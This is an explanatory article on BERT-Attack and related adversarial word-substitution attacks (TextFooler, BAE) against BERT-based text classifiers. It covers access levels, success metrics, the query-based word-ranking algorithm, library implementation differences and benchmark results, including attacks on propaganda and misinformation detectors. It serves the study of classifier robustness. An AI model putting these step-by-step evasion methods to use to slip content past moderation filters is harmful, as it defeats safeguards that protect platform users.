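# BERT-Attack and its black-box adaptations against text classifiers

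## Text classifiers, masked language models and what an attacker can see

BERT-Attack is a method for making a text classifier mislabel a text by changing a few of its words. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and most of the classifiers it attacked were also versions of BERT. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the idea as turning BERT against models fine-tuned from it.

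The original BERT-Attack was already a black-box attack, because it doesn't need the classifier's internal weights. Many attacks on neural networks need the weights to compute the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each input number changed a little. BERT-Attack instead uses the scores that the classifier returns with each answer, often several hundred times for a single text. Later researchers have built versions for attackers who can see less of the classifier. The question is how well the method works when the attacker gets fewer answers, labels without scores, or nothing.

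### What a classifier returns

Most classifiers in this literature start from a model that someone else has already trained on a large body of text. In *BERT* (2018), Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google trained theirs on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. For each task, they then added one new layer and trained the whole network again on labelled examples. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

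The new layer turns BERT's internal summary of the text into one number per possible label, the logit $z_k$ for label $k$. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. Here, "score" means either a logit or a probability. The victim is the classifier under attack, and a query is a text that the attacker submits to it.

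An attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can see the classifier's scores or only its labels. Suppose a review classifier gives a text logits of 2.0 for positive and 0 for negative, which the softmax turns into 88% positive. The attacker swaps one word, and the positive logit drops to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, but the label is still positive. An attacker who can see scores knows that the swap was worth keeping, while one who sees only labels has used a query and learned almost nothing.

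### Sub-word tokens and masked words

BERT reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, in which common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), "lossless" becomes "loss" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. Li and colleagues call this scheme byte-pair encoding, but BERT uses WordPiece, which *DPRK-BERT* (2021) says builds its vocabulary in a similar way. Either scheme makes substitution harder for an attacker, because a model that predicts single tokens has no ready-made replacement for a word that spans two or three of them.

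BERT is a masked language model, trained mainly to fill in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and BERT had to predict the original token at each of those positions from the words on both sides. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. An attacker can use the most probable tokens as candidate replacements for the word at that position.

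Fine-tuning texts have no blanks in them, so Devlin and colleagues did not want BERT to rely on seeing blanks. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT had to predict the original token in every case. It can therefore make predictions at positions where the word is visible, and BERT-Attack uses it this way.

These probabilities measure how well a word fits the sentence, not whether it preserves the original meaning. Li and colleagues point out that if the last word of "I like the cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well. They also warn that the model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. This is a problem when attacking a sentiment classifier, because "good" and "terrible" fit most of the same contexts. Swapping one for the other will change the classifier's label, but only because the review now expresses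 a different opinion.

### What counts as an adversarial example

That sort of swap should not count as a success. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition. Suppose the victim $h$ correctly assigns the label $y$ to a text $x$. An altered text $x'$ is an adversarial example if $h(x') \neq y$ and $x'$ is imperceptibly close to $x$, meaning that a typical human would still label $x'$ correctly.

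The definition comes from work on images, and it fits them better. In the classic case, a classifier confidently labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added. The noisy picture plainly still shows a panda, but altered text has to be checked, since inserting the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore require that the altered text fool the victim, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its correct label. They observe that the problem becomes trivial without the last requirement, because an attack can just replace "amazing" with "awful".

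It can be hard to judge whether an attack has preserved a text's meaning and correct label. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) give an example from BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. They ran BERT-Attack on a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left", which the victim classifier had correctly classified as using a propaganda technique, with 94.76% certainty. After 26 reformulations, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier's output changed to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example. One could object that the replacement changes the sentence's argument, since "despite" concedes something and "given" offers it as a reason, but the loaded phrase remains and the correct label is very probably unchanged.

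### Why gradients suit images better than text

An image is a grid of numbers, and changing those numbers slightly still leaves a valid image. An attacker who has the victim model's weights can compute the gradient of its error with respect to every pixel, then shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error. One such step is sometimes enough to make the model misclassify the image.

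A token is an entry in a list, and BERT looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of several hundred numbers. Gradients with respect to the embedding are easy to compute, but a gradient step produces a vector that lies between those in the list and corresponds to no word. The obvious fix is to move to the nearest vector that belongs to a word. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind, and the output tended towards what they call word salad.

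An attacker can still use gradients to rank possible word swaps by their expected effect on the victim model's error, and then substitute only actual words. HotFlip does this, and it was fairly competitive with the other attacks that Xu and colleagues compared.

Guo and colleagues found a more thorough way round. They optimise probabilities instead of words. For each position $i$ in the text their attack keeps a probability $\pi_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and feeds the victim the weighted average of the embeddings:

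$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

This expression is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities, with penalties for clumsy language and for drifting from the original meaning. The attack then samples tokens from the probabilities until a text fools the victim or it reaches a limit. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński, 2023) criticises earlier methods for converting all the tokens at once, which creates a considerable gap between the loss on the averaged vectors and the loss on the finished text. Gaiński's attack converts in several steps and re-optimises along the way to compensate for this gap.

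On AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, the gradient-based attack by Guo and colleagues reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which sees only the model's output scores, reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%. It achieved most of the same reduction without gradients, but the comparison does not isolate the value of access to the weights, because the two methods differ in nearly everything else as well.

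### Four levels of access

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can see of the victim model, but their terms overlap in confusing ways. The names in the left column are the ones to remember.

| Level of access | What the attacker gets from the victim | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, and therefore gradients | |
| Score access | A probability or logit for each label | Soft-label, score-based |
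| Label-only | The predicted label | Hard-label, decision-based |
| No queries | Nothing before the finished text goes in | Hard black-box, query-free |

Outsiders rarely have white-box access. Researchers study it anyway to test systems against the worst case, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores but not its gradients can still measure how a change to the text affects the score, by submitting the changed text and comparing the results. Each measurement takes one query. BERT-Attack works this way. It masks the words of a text one at a time to find those that affect the victim model's score most, then tries replacing them with candidates from BERT.

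Label-only access breaks that procedure. Hiding one word in a two-hundred-word review almost never changes the label, so nearly every word looks equally unimportant. Label-only access may also be more common in practice. According to *LBA* (2026), most real-world services return no confidence scores, although NIST describes commercial cloud services as returning either labels or confidences. An attacker who sees only labels usually has a limited number of queries too. *PivotAttack* (2026) defines the problem as finding a text with the same meaning and a different label within a query budget $B$. Such a budget can also apply to attackers who see scores.

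*Q-FAKER* (2025) sets the strictest conditions for an attack without queries: the attacker sees no predicted labels, does not have the victim's training data, and gets one attempt per text. The attacker prepares each text on their own substitute model, hoping that a text that fools the substitute will also fool the victim. This is a transfer attack, but some transfer attacks do query the victim. Some attackers train the substitute on the victim's answers. To attack an unknown model, Guo and colleagues sample many texts from probabilities they optimised on another model and submit them until one works, which requires the victim's labels but not its scores. Because "transfer" only describes where the attacker prepared the text, a reader still has to check how often the attacker queried the victim.

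Przybyła and colleagues use the term "grey-box" for the setting in BODEGA, where the attacker has score access, a general description of the victim's architecture, and the victim's training data. They consider full white-box access unrealistic for a content filter on a social network, and a pure black box too strict because so many developers build on the same few models. Li and colleagues call the setting of BERT-Attack "black-box", although the attack is the same and uses scores in both cases. The extra knowledge helps an attacker who wants a substitute model, since training on the victim's own data is a good way to get one.

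### Measuring an attack

Papers report the main result as either after-attack accuracy or attack success rate. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts the victim originally labeled correctly whose label the attack changed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that counting only these texts separates the effect of the attack from the classifier's existing mistakes.

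If $A_0$ is the accuracy before the attack and $A_1$ the accuracy after it, and the attack leaves the texts that were already wrong alone, one form converts into the other. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, BERT-Attack took a fine-tuned BERT from 90.9% to 11.4%:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} = \frac{90.9 - 11.4}{90.9} \approx 87\%$$

Out of 1,000 reviews, the victim classified 909 correctly before the attack and 114 after it, so the attack changed 795 of the 909, or 87.5%. Subtracting 11.4 from 100 would give 88.6%, because it counts the victim's own 91 errors as successes for the attack. The difference is small for an accurate victim but can be large for a poor one. The formula also fails where a study counts every changed decision as a success, including changes from wrong to right, as the untargeted tests in BODEGA do.

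A success rate means little by itself, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by rewriting the whole text. Three other numbers make it interpretable.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports the perturbation rate, which is the share of words that the attack changed, averaged over the adversarial examples. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words, or nine to ten words in a review of average length (215 words). On AG News, where texts average 43 words, it changed 15.4%, or six to seven words, which is hard to overlook in a short news item.

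Researchers usually measure semantic similarity by using a second neural network, often the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, then reporting the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. BERT-Attack scored 0.86 on IMDB and 0.63 on AG News. These figures deserve some suspicion because Li and colleagues filtered out less similar examples, so the averages partly reflect the threshold they chose. Xu and colleagues also found that one gradient-based attack produced incoherent sentences that sometimes got good similarity scores.

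Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the limits placed on its changes to the text. They kept the search procedure of TextFooler, an older score-access attack that replaces words with near neighbours in a table of word vectors, but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. Success against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp restaurant and business reviews. When they removed only the limit on word vectors, IMDB success rose to 87.1%. Nearly all of TextFooler's original success rate therefore depended on which words it accepted as synonyms. They did not test BERT-Attack, and the drop may not be the same size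 for it, but its candidates come from a model that is not trained to identify synonyms.

The last number is the query count, the average number of texts submitted to the victim for each text under attack. BERT-Attack needed 454 on IMDB. Methods with similar success rates can have very different query counts. Under their strict limits, Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search, which settles one word at a time, with a genetic algorithm that recombines populations of altered texts. On short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time and used about 4,432 queries per text, while TextFooler's search succeeded 10.6% of the time and used 27. An attacker who pays for each query, or whose account the service will block after a hundred odd-looking submissions, would choose TextFooler's search despite its slightly lower success rate.

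## How BERT-Attack works without gradients

BERT-Attack queries the victim classifier to find the words that most affect its prediction. It then replaces those words one at a time, using further queries to test the replacements, until the label changes. The replacements come from a separate copy of BERT that the attacker runs locally, which requires no queries to the victim and no training for the attack.

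### Ranking the words

Let $S$ be the text under attack and $o_y(S)$ the victim's logit for the correct label $y$. To find out how much a word $w_i$ matters, the attacker hides it, submits the text again and records how far the logit falls. Li and colleagues call the result the word's importance score:

$$I(w_i) = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text with a mask token in place of $w_i$. A text of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ queries, one for the original and one for each masked version. The attacker then sorts the words by importance and starts with the highest. Words whose masking raised the victim's logit for the correct label have negative scores and go to the bottom of the list.

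This subtraction stands in for a gradient. A program that can evaluate a function $f$, but has no formula for its derivative, can estimate the derivative from two nearby points:

$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+h) - f(x)}{h}$$

The difference in the numerator is a finite difference. An attacker can measure one for a pixel by making it very slightly brighter. A word like "superb" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so BERT-Attack makes one large change by removing the word.

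An attacker with white-box access could estimate all the importance scores at once. If each word is a single token, $e_i$ is the embedding of $w_i$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the embedding of the mask token, then

$$I(w_i) \approx (e_i - e_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i}\, o_y(S)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the victim give the gradient at every position, while BERT-Attack needs a query for each word. The extra queries make the ranking somewhat more accurate, because BERT-Attack measures the actual drop in the correct label's score, whereas the gradient formula gives a linear estimate over a step that isn't small. Li and colleagues liken their ranking to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on images that shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error.

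Hiding words one at a time can still mislead the attacker. If a review praises "superb acting and a superb script", hiding either "superb" leaves the other in place, so both may get low importance scores even though together they decide the label. The importance score also measures the effect of removing a word, while the attacker needs to know the effect of replacing it. An important word may have no replacement that both lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and keeps the meaning.

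The formula uses logits, but a service may return only probabilities, and the two can rank words differently. With two labels, the probability depends on the gap between their logits. Some words matter because they lower the wrong label's logit. Hiding one of them changes the probability but may leave $o_y$ unchanged, in which case the formula gives the word a score of zero. Probabilities, however, barely change when the victim is very confident. If hiding a word narrows the gap between the logits from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

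Ranking the words takes many queries on long texts: about 216 of the 454 that BERT-Attack uses on an average IMDB review, compared with about 44 of 213 on AG News. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) identifies this step as the problem when queries are limited, and tests a version that puts the words in random order instead.

Attacking words in random order weakens BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues tested this on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The attack cut accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% with its normal ranking, to 20.2% with a random one and to 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Even the worst order caused most of the drop in accuracy, so on these short texts the supply of replacement words seems to matter more than the order of attack.

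The choice of replacement for a hidden word appears to matter less. Li and colleagues use the mask token. Two open-source libraries that include the attack, OpenAttack and TextAttack, use the token that BERT reserves for words it can't represent. An attacker can also delete the word, which is the safest choice against a remote service, which may not recognise either special token. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared search procedures for attacks on text and found that rankings based on the unknown-word token and on deletion performed about equally well.

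The same comparison included a ranking called PWWS, which also considers how far the best available replacement for each word would lower the score. PWWS produced significantly more successes than either simple ranking but needed far more queries. In 8 of 15 experiments, it used more queries than a greedy search, which skips the ranking and tests every possible replacement before each change. The greedy search also succeeded more often than PWWS, by 2.5% on average. BERT-Attack's simple ranking therefore seems a reasonable choice for an attacker with a limited number of queries.

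### Getting candidates from BERT

Next, the attacker runs the whole unmasked text through their own copy of BERT once and keeps the $K$ most probable tokens at every position as candidates. OpenAttack sets $K$ to 36.

Li and colleagues leave the words unmasked partly to stay close to the original meaning. In "I like the cat", "dog" fits a blank as well as "cat" does, but if "cat" stays in the input, BERT's prediction draws on the word itself as well as its neighbours, and the candidates tend to be closer to it. Leaving the words unmasked is also faster, because a single pass over the text covers all the positions, while masking would require a new pass for every word the attacker wants to replace. TextAttack's candidate-generating module, *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, offers both BERT-Attack's method and that of BAE, a very similar attack that masks the word first.

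BERT-Attack doesn't mask the word it is replacing, so BERT often ranks that same word first. The attacker has to discard it, which often leaves at most 35 usable candidates from 36 predictions.

The single pass also generates every candidate list before the attack changes any words. If the attack later replaces "superb", the candidates for the words around it are still based on a sentence that contained "superb". OpenAttack works this way, while TextAttack runs BERT again on the current text each time it moves to a new word. This takes more computing time but keeps the candidates suited to their surroundings.

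Two filters then remove unsuitable candidates. The first removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "and", using a list from the language-processing toolkit NLTK. That list includes "no" and "not", so the filter also prevents the attack from reversing a sentence's meaning by swapping in one of those words, such as changing "truly good" to "not good".

For sentiment classifiers, Li and colleagues also remove antonyms with a synonym dictionary. Without this filter, the search would probably replace "superb" with "terrible" rather than a synonym, because "terrible" lowers the score more. OpenAttack leaves the antonym filter off by default. TextAttack has no such filter and relies on a check that the whole altered text has a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 to the original. One reversed adjective in a long review is unlikely to push the similarity below that threshold.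 With default settings, both libraries therefore run a more permissive attack than the one Li and colleagues describe.

### Replacing words one at a time

The attack then goes down the ranked list. For each word, it submits the text with one candidate after another in that position. If the victim's label changes, the attack stops and returns the altered text. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

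This search is greedy, so it takes the best change available for each word and never reconsiders it. That saves queries, but an early replacement stays in the text even if a later one would have been enough by itself. The perturbation rate can therefore overstate how many changes were needed to change the classifier's prediction.

The attack also accepts the first candidate that changes the label, so it never tries later ones that might also change it and keep the meaning better. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) use this early stop to explain why doubling $K$ from 36 to 72, in a modified version they call BAm, less than doubled the number of queries.

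A hard text could otherwise keep the attack going for a very long time, so Li and colleagues limit it to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the most important words. The number of queries $Q$ then has an upper bound:

$$Q \leq 1 + n + \epsilon n K$$

Li et al. told TextAttack's developers that they used $K = 48$ and set $\epsilon$ to 40% for most datasets. For an IMDB review of average length, the bound is $1 + 215 + 86 \times 48 = 4{,}344$ queries. The reported average of 454 is about a tenth of that, which fits their remark that the 40% limit is there only for very hard texts and that most attacks need few changes.

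The attack uses the victim's scores to rank the words and, when no candidate has changed the label, to choose which candidate to keep. The stopping rule needs only the label. However, the label usually comes from the score, and with two labels the cut-off is typically 0.5, as Przybyła and colleagues note. An operator who moves the cut-off changes how far the attacker has to shift the score.

### A worked example

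The numbers in this example are invented. The victim model gives the sentence "The acting was superb and the story moved quickly" a probability of 0.92 for "positive", the correct label. The example uses only three BERT candidates per word to keep it short.

| Queries | Texts submitted | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original sentence | 0.92 | Starting point |
| 2–10 | The sentence with each of its nine words hidden in turn | 0.55 without "superb", 0.81 without "quickly", at least 0.88 for the others | "superb" ranks first, "quickly" second |
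| 11–13 | "excellent", "good" and "decent" in place of "superb" | 0.93, 0.79, 0.58 | The attack keeps "decent" |
| 14–16 | "fast", "swiftly" and "rapidly" in place of "quickly" | 0.57, 0.53, 0.44 | The label changes and the attack stops |

The attack uses $1 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 16$ queries. With 36 candidates for each of the two words, it could have needed up to $1 + 9 + 36 + 36 = 82$. It returns "The acting was decent and the story moved rapidly", which the victim labels negative.

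Most people would probably still call that sentence positive, so it counts as an adversarial example. But "decent" is weaker praise than "superb", and a good classifier should be less confident that a milder review is positive. Part of the drop from 0.92 to 0.58 is therefore correct. The search keeps whichever candidate lowers the positive score most, so in a sentiment task it often picks less positive words. The filters catch only outright opposites, so these milder words get through.

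The example also shows why an importance score only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a word. Hiding "quickly" lowered the probability by 0.11, yet replacing it with the near-synonym "rapidly" lowered it by 0.14. This is partly because the same change in logits moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 1. In logits, hiding "quickly" narrowed the gap between the labels by 0.99, while the swap narrowed it by only 0.56. The swap was enough to change the predicted label because "decent" had already removed most of the victim's margin.

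With label-only access, the first 15 queries would all have returned "positive", so the attacker would have had no reason to begin with "superb" and no way to tell that "decent" was a better choice than "excellent".

If the victim model had required a probability of at least 0.6 to label a review positive, "decent" alone would have changed the label at the thirteenth query, and the attack would have ended sooner.

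### Words that BERT splits into pieces

The description so far assumes that each word is a single token. When BERT splits a word into pieces, as with "lossless", its pass over the text gives $K$ predictions for each piece but none for the whole word. BERT-Attack therefore builds replacements by combining the predictions for the pieces. A word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ combinations, each of which is joined into a single string.

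Most of the strings are nonsense, so the attacker ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sequence is to a language model. If BERT gives the pieces of a combination the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_t$, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \ln p_j\right)$$

Two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 10, while two pieces at 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means a more plausible combination. The attacker keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest perplexity as candidates and can query the victim only with these. Ranking the combinations requires no extra queries, but it can take a lot of computing time. With $K = 36$, a word of two pieces has 1,296 combinations, a word of three has 46,656 and a word of four has about 1.7 million.

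Przybyła and colleagues switched this step off for BODEGA because it was "prohibitively slow for longer documents". Without it, the attack skips any word that BERT splits, however important the word is. Leaving out the combinations weakened the attack only slightly in tests by Li and colleagues, raising after-attack accuracy from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp reviews and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI.

Li and colleagues also report that the combinations raised the running time only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds per IMDB review. That increase seems too small for a program that ranks tens of thousands of combinations for each three-piece word, but a cap on their number would explain it. OpenAttack has such a cap. It takes only the top four predictions for each piece and scores at most 24 combinations. It also feeds the pieces to BERT without the surrounding sentence, so the perplexity reflects how plausible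 a string is in isolation.

TextAttack kept the full enumeration, and its developers warned that the attack is "super slow". They later cut the default $K$ from 48 to 8 to keep the running time manageable, according to TextAttack's newer documentation. For a word of three pieces, this reduces the number of combinations from 110,592 to 512.

TextAttack's code in 2024 also contained a mistake. It computed the perplexity of every combination, which was slow, and sorted the list, but didn't store the sorted version, so it took the first $K$ combinations in the order in which it had generated them. Because that order varies the last piece fastest, nearly all the candidates for a two-piece word had the same first piece.

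### One name, several programs

Results reported for "BERT-Attack" may come from any of several programs, which have different limits on what they can change.

| Setting | Li and colleagues | OpenAttack | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that hides a word | Mask token | Unknown-word token | Unknown-word token |
| Candidates per word ($K$) | 48, according to the authors | 36 | 8, formerly 48 |
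| Share of words the attack may change | 40% for most datasets | About 20% | 40% |
| Antonym filter | On for sentiment tasks | Off by default | None |
| Check on the similarity of whole texts | After the attack | None | During the search, at least 0.2 |
| Combinations for split words | $K^t$, ranked by perplexity | At most 24 | $K^t$ |

The timing of the similarity check affects what a success rate means. Li and colleagues finished all their attacks and then discarded the altered texts that fell below a similarity threshold. They told TextAttack's developers that they had set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. TextAttack applies one threshold to every dataset and checks each altered text during the search, so it can try another candidate when one fails. A text that Li and colleagues discarded got no second attempt. Because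 they used a lower threshold for MNLI than for IMDB, their success rates on the two datasets also reflect different standards of similarity.

OpenAttack's code uses a different kind of threshold, which removes candidates whose raw BERT score is below 0.3. This score measures how well a word fits its position, not semantic similarity, which is how Lewoniewski and colleagues describe the threshold. "Terrible" can therefore pass as easily as "excellent". When Li and colleagues tested a cut-off on unlikely candidates, it reduced queries on IMDB from 454 to 440 and left the victim's accuracy one percentage point higher.

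OpenAttack's ranking also differs from the published formula. It uses probabilities instead of logits, and when hiding a word changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. With two labels, this doubles the word's score.

The code also never ranks the last word of a text. This is harmless if the text ends in a full stop with a space before it, because OpenAttack splits texts at spaces and so treats the full stop as the last word. In the worked example, however, OpenAttack would have skipped "quickly" and had to look for its second replacement elsewhere in the sentence.

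Another flaw affects the altered texts. OpenAttack tries candidates directly in its working copy of the text, and if none of the candidates for a word lowers the score, it leaves the last one in place instead of restoring the original word. These leftover words don't count toward the 20% allowance for changes. A successful attack can therefore return a text with replacements that did nothing to fool the victim, including some that raised its confidence in the correct label. BODEGA uses OpenAttack's version, so its similarity scores for BERT-Attack may be somewhat lower than a corrected program would achieve.

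## Experiments on classifiers that return scores

Li and colleagues first tested BERT-Attack with their own program, and researchers still compare new attacks with the results. The team took 1,000 test texts from each dataset and attacked BERT classifiers fine-tuned for the same tasks. They compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and a genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, both of which also need the classifier's scores.

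### The 2020 results

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), follows the same two steps as BERT-Attack but takes its replacements from a table of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It ranks the words by deleting each one in turn, then looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of each important word. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech or that, according to a sentence encoder, change the meaning of the whole text too much. If several of the remaining words change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar, while BERT-Attack takes the first that works.

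The table of vectors gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence, which causes odd mistakes. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money". BERT's candidates depend on the surrounding words, so they should fit better.

Each cell below gives the after-attack accuracy, the share of words changed and the number of queries per text.

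| Dataset (average length) | Accuracy before | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (215 words) | 90.9% | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 45.7%, 4.9%, 6,493 |
| Yelp (157 words) | 95.6% | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 | 31.0%, 10.1%, 6,137 |
| AG News (43 words) | 94.2% | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 51%, 16.9%, 3,495 |
| Fake news (885 words) | 97.8% | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 58.3%, 1.1%, 28,508 |

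Li and colleagues write that the average after-attack accuracy is "lower than 10%". In their table, this is true only if the average includes the three sentence-pair datasets and uses the results for attacks on the second sentence of each pair, which gives 9.3%. With the results for attacks on the first sentence, the average is 12.0%. The four classification datasets alone average about 10.7%.

BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler in accuracy is also small, between 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points. If the two attacks had been run on independent samples of 1,000 texts each, only the fake-news gap would exceed two standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both attacks used the same test texts, and all four gaps favor BERT-Attack. Its advantage in efficiency is much clearer. BERT-Attack needed 40% fewer queries on AG News and at least 60% fewer on the other three datasets,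 and it changed fewer words on all four.

This comparison is fairer than most because BERT-Attack and TextFooler probably faced the same trained classifiers. The TextFooler figures for IMDB, AG News and fake news are identical to those Jin and colleagues had published, as are the classifiers' original accuracies. The genetic attack was so slow that its IMDB and fake-news figures come from only 50 texts each, but its deficit is far too large to be due to sampling error.

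The fake-news set was the hardest to attack. Jin and colleagues had the same difficulty with TextFooler and found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse. In an average article, BERT-Attack changed only about ten words, compared with about 104 for TextFooler, but it used more than 1,500 queries, over half of them to rank the words.

BERT-Attack's results are less favourable on sentence pairs, in which the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. On the hypotheses in SNLI, a collection based on image captions, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0% and BERT-Attack to 7.4%. However, BERT-Attack used 16 queries to TextFooler's 60, and it did better on the longer premises. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, and Li and colleagues suggest that replacements based on context make less sense in very short texts.

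Successful attacks on sentence pairs also deserve more suspicion than those on reviews, because the classifier may be right to change its answer. Jin and colleagues point out that if "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", a premise about a kid no longer implies it.

### What each part of the attack contributes

On MNLI, BERT-Attack still caused most of its usual drop in accuracy when it took the words in random order. But this version still used the victim's scores to choose each replacement, and it compensated for the random order by changing more of the text, 12.2% of words instead of 8.8%. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker without scores could do nearly as well by picking words at random.

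Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on TextFooler but held the share of changed words constant. Replacing words in random order instead of ranked order raised accuracy under attack from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. The attacks and datasets differ, so the two experiments can't be compared exactly. Together, though, they suggest that ranking matters mainly because it reduces the number of changes needed, and so matters less when an attacker may change more words.

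Li and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as the number of candidates per word, $K$, increased, while semantic similarity fell by less than 2%. They concluded that the extra candidates were still reasonable. This is weak evidence for long texts, because one bad word barely changes a similarity score computed over the whole text.

Replacing words that BERT splits into pieces modestly raised the success rate and also kept the altered text closer to the original. Without this step, the attack on MNLI premises changed 9.3% of words instead of 7.9%, and similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The attacker presumably had to replace several less important words when the best target was a split one.

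BERT-Attack was fast for 2020, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack. Its running time and query count were lower than TextFooler's by almost the same factor, which fits Li and colleagues' remark that querying the victim model takes most of the time.

The experiments also included attacks on classifiers other than the standard BERT. One of these classifiers was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word after another.

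| Dataset | Victim | Accuracy before | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | BERT-large | 98.2% | 12.4% | 2.9% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Yelp | BERT-large | 97.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as the standard model but was almost as vulnerable to the attack. On IMDB, the attack success rate was about 87% against both models. On Yelp, it was 95% against the standard model and 92% against BERT-large.

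Li and colleagues did not include TextFooler in this comparison, but it would have lowered accuracy the most on IMDB. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an LSTM that also started at 89.8% to 0.3%, though it changed nearly twice as many words as BERT-Attack. It was therefore doubtful from the start that BERT-Attack was simply the stronger of the two.

### BAE and CLARE: inserting and merging words

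*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) appeared at about the same time as BERT-Attack and describes a similar attack, which masks a word before using BERT to predict replacements. To make up for hiding the original word, it filters the 50 best predictions, keeping only those that are the same part of speech and reach a similarity of 0.8 according to a sentence encoder.

BAE can also insert words. It puts a mask beside an important word and lets BERT fill it, which might turn "a film" into "a lovely film". Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions against a fine-tuned BERT that scored 85% on IMDB:

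| Attack | Accuracy left on IMDB |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 32% |
| BAE, replacing only | 46% |
| BAE, inserting only | 31% |
| BAE, replacing or inserting at each position | 22% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting at each position | 16% |

The replacing-only version, which is the closest to BERT-Attack, did worse than TextFooler. It also did worse on six of the seven datasets when the victim was BERT. Against LSTMs and convolutional networks, which don't derive from BERT, it beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests.

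Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT is a poor source of replacement words for attacking a BERT classifier. The classifier started with the same parameters as the model that proposes the replacements, so those words may fit what it learned in pretraining too well to change its output much. If so, BERT-Attack's central idea of using BERT to attack BERT slightly weakens the attack.

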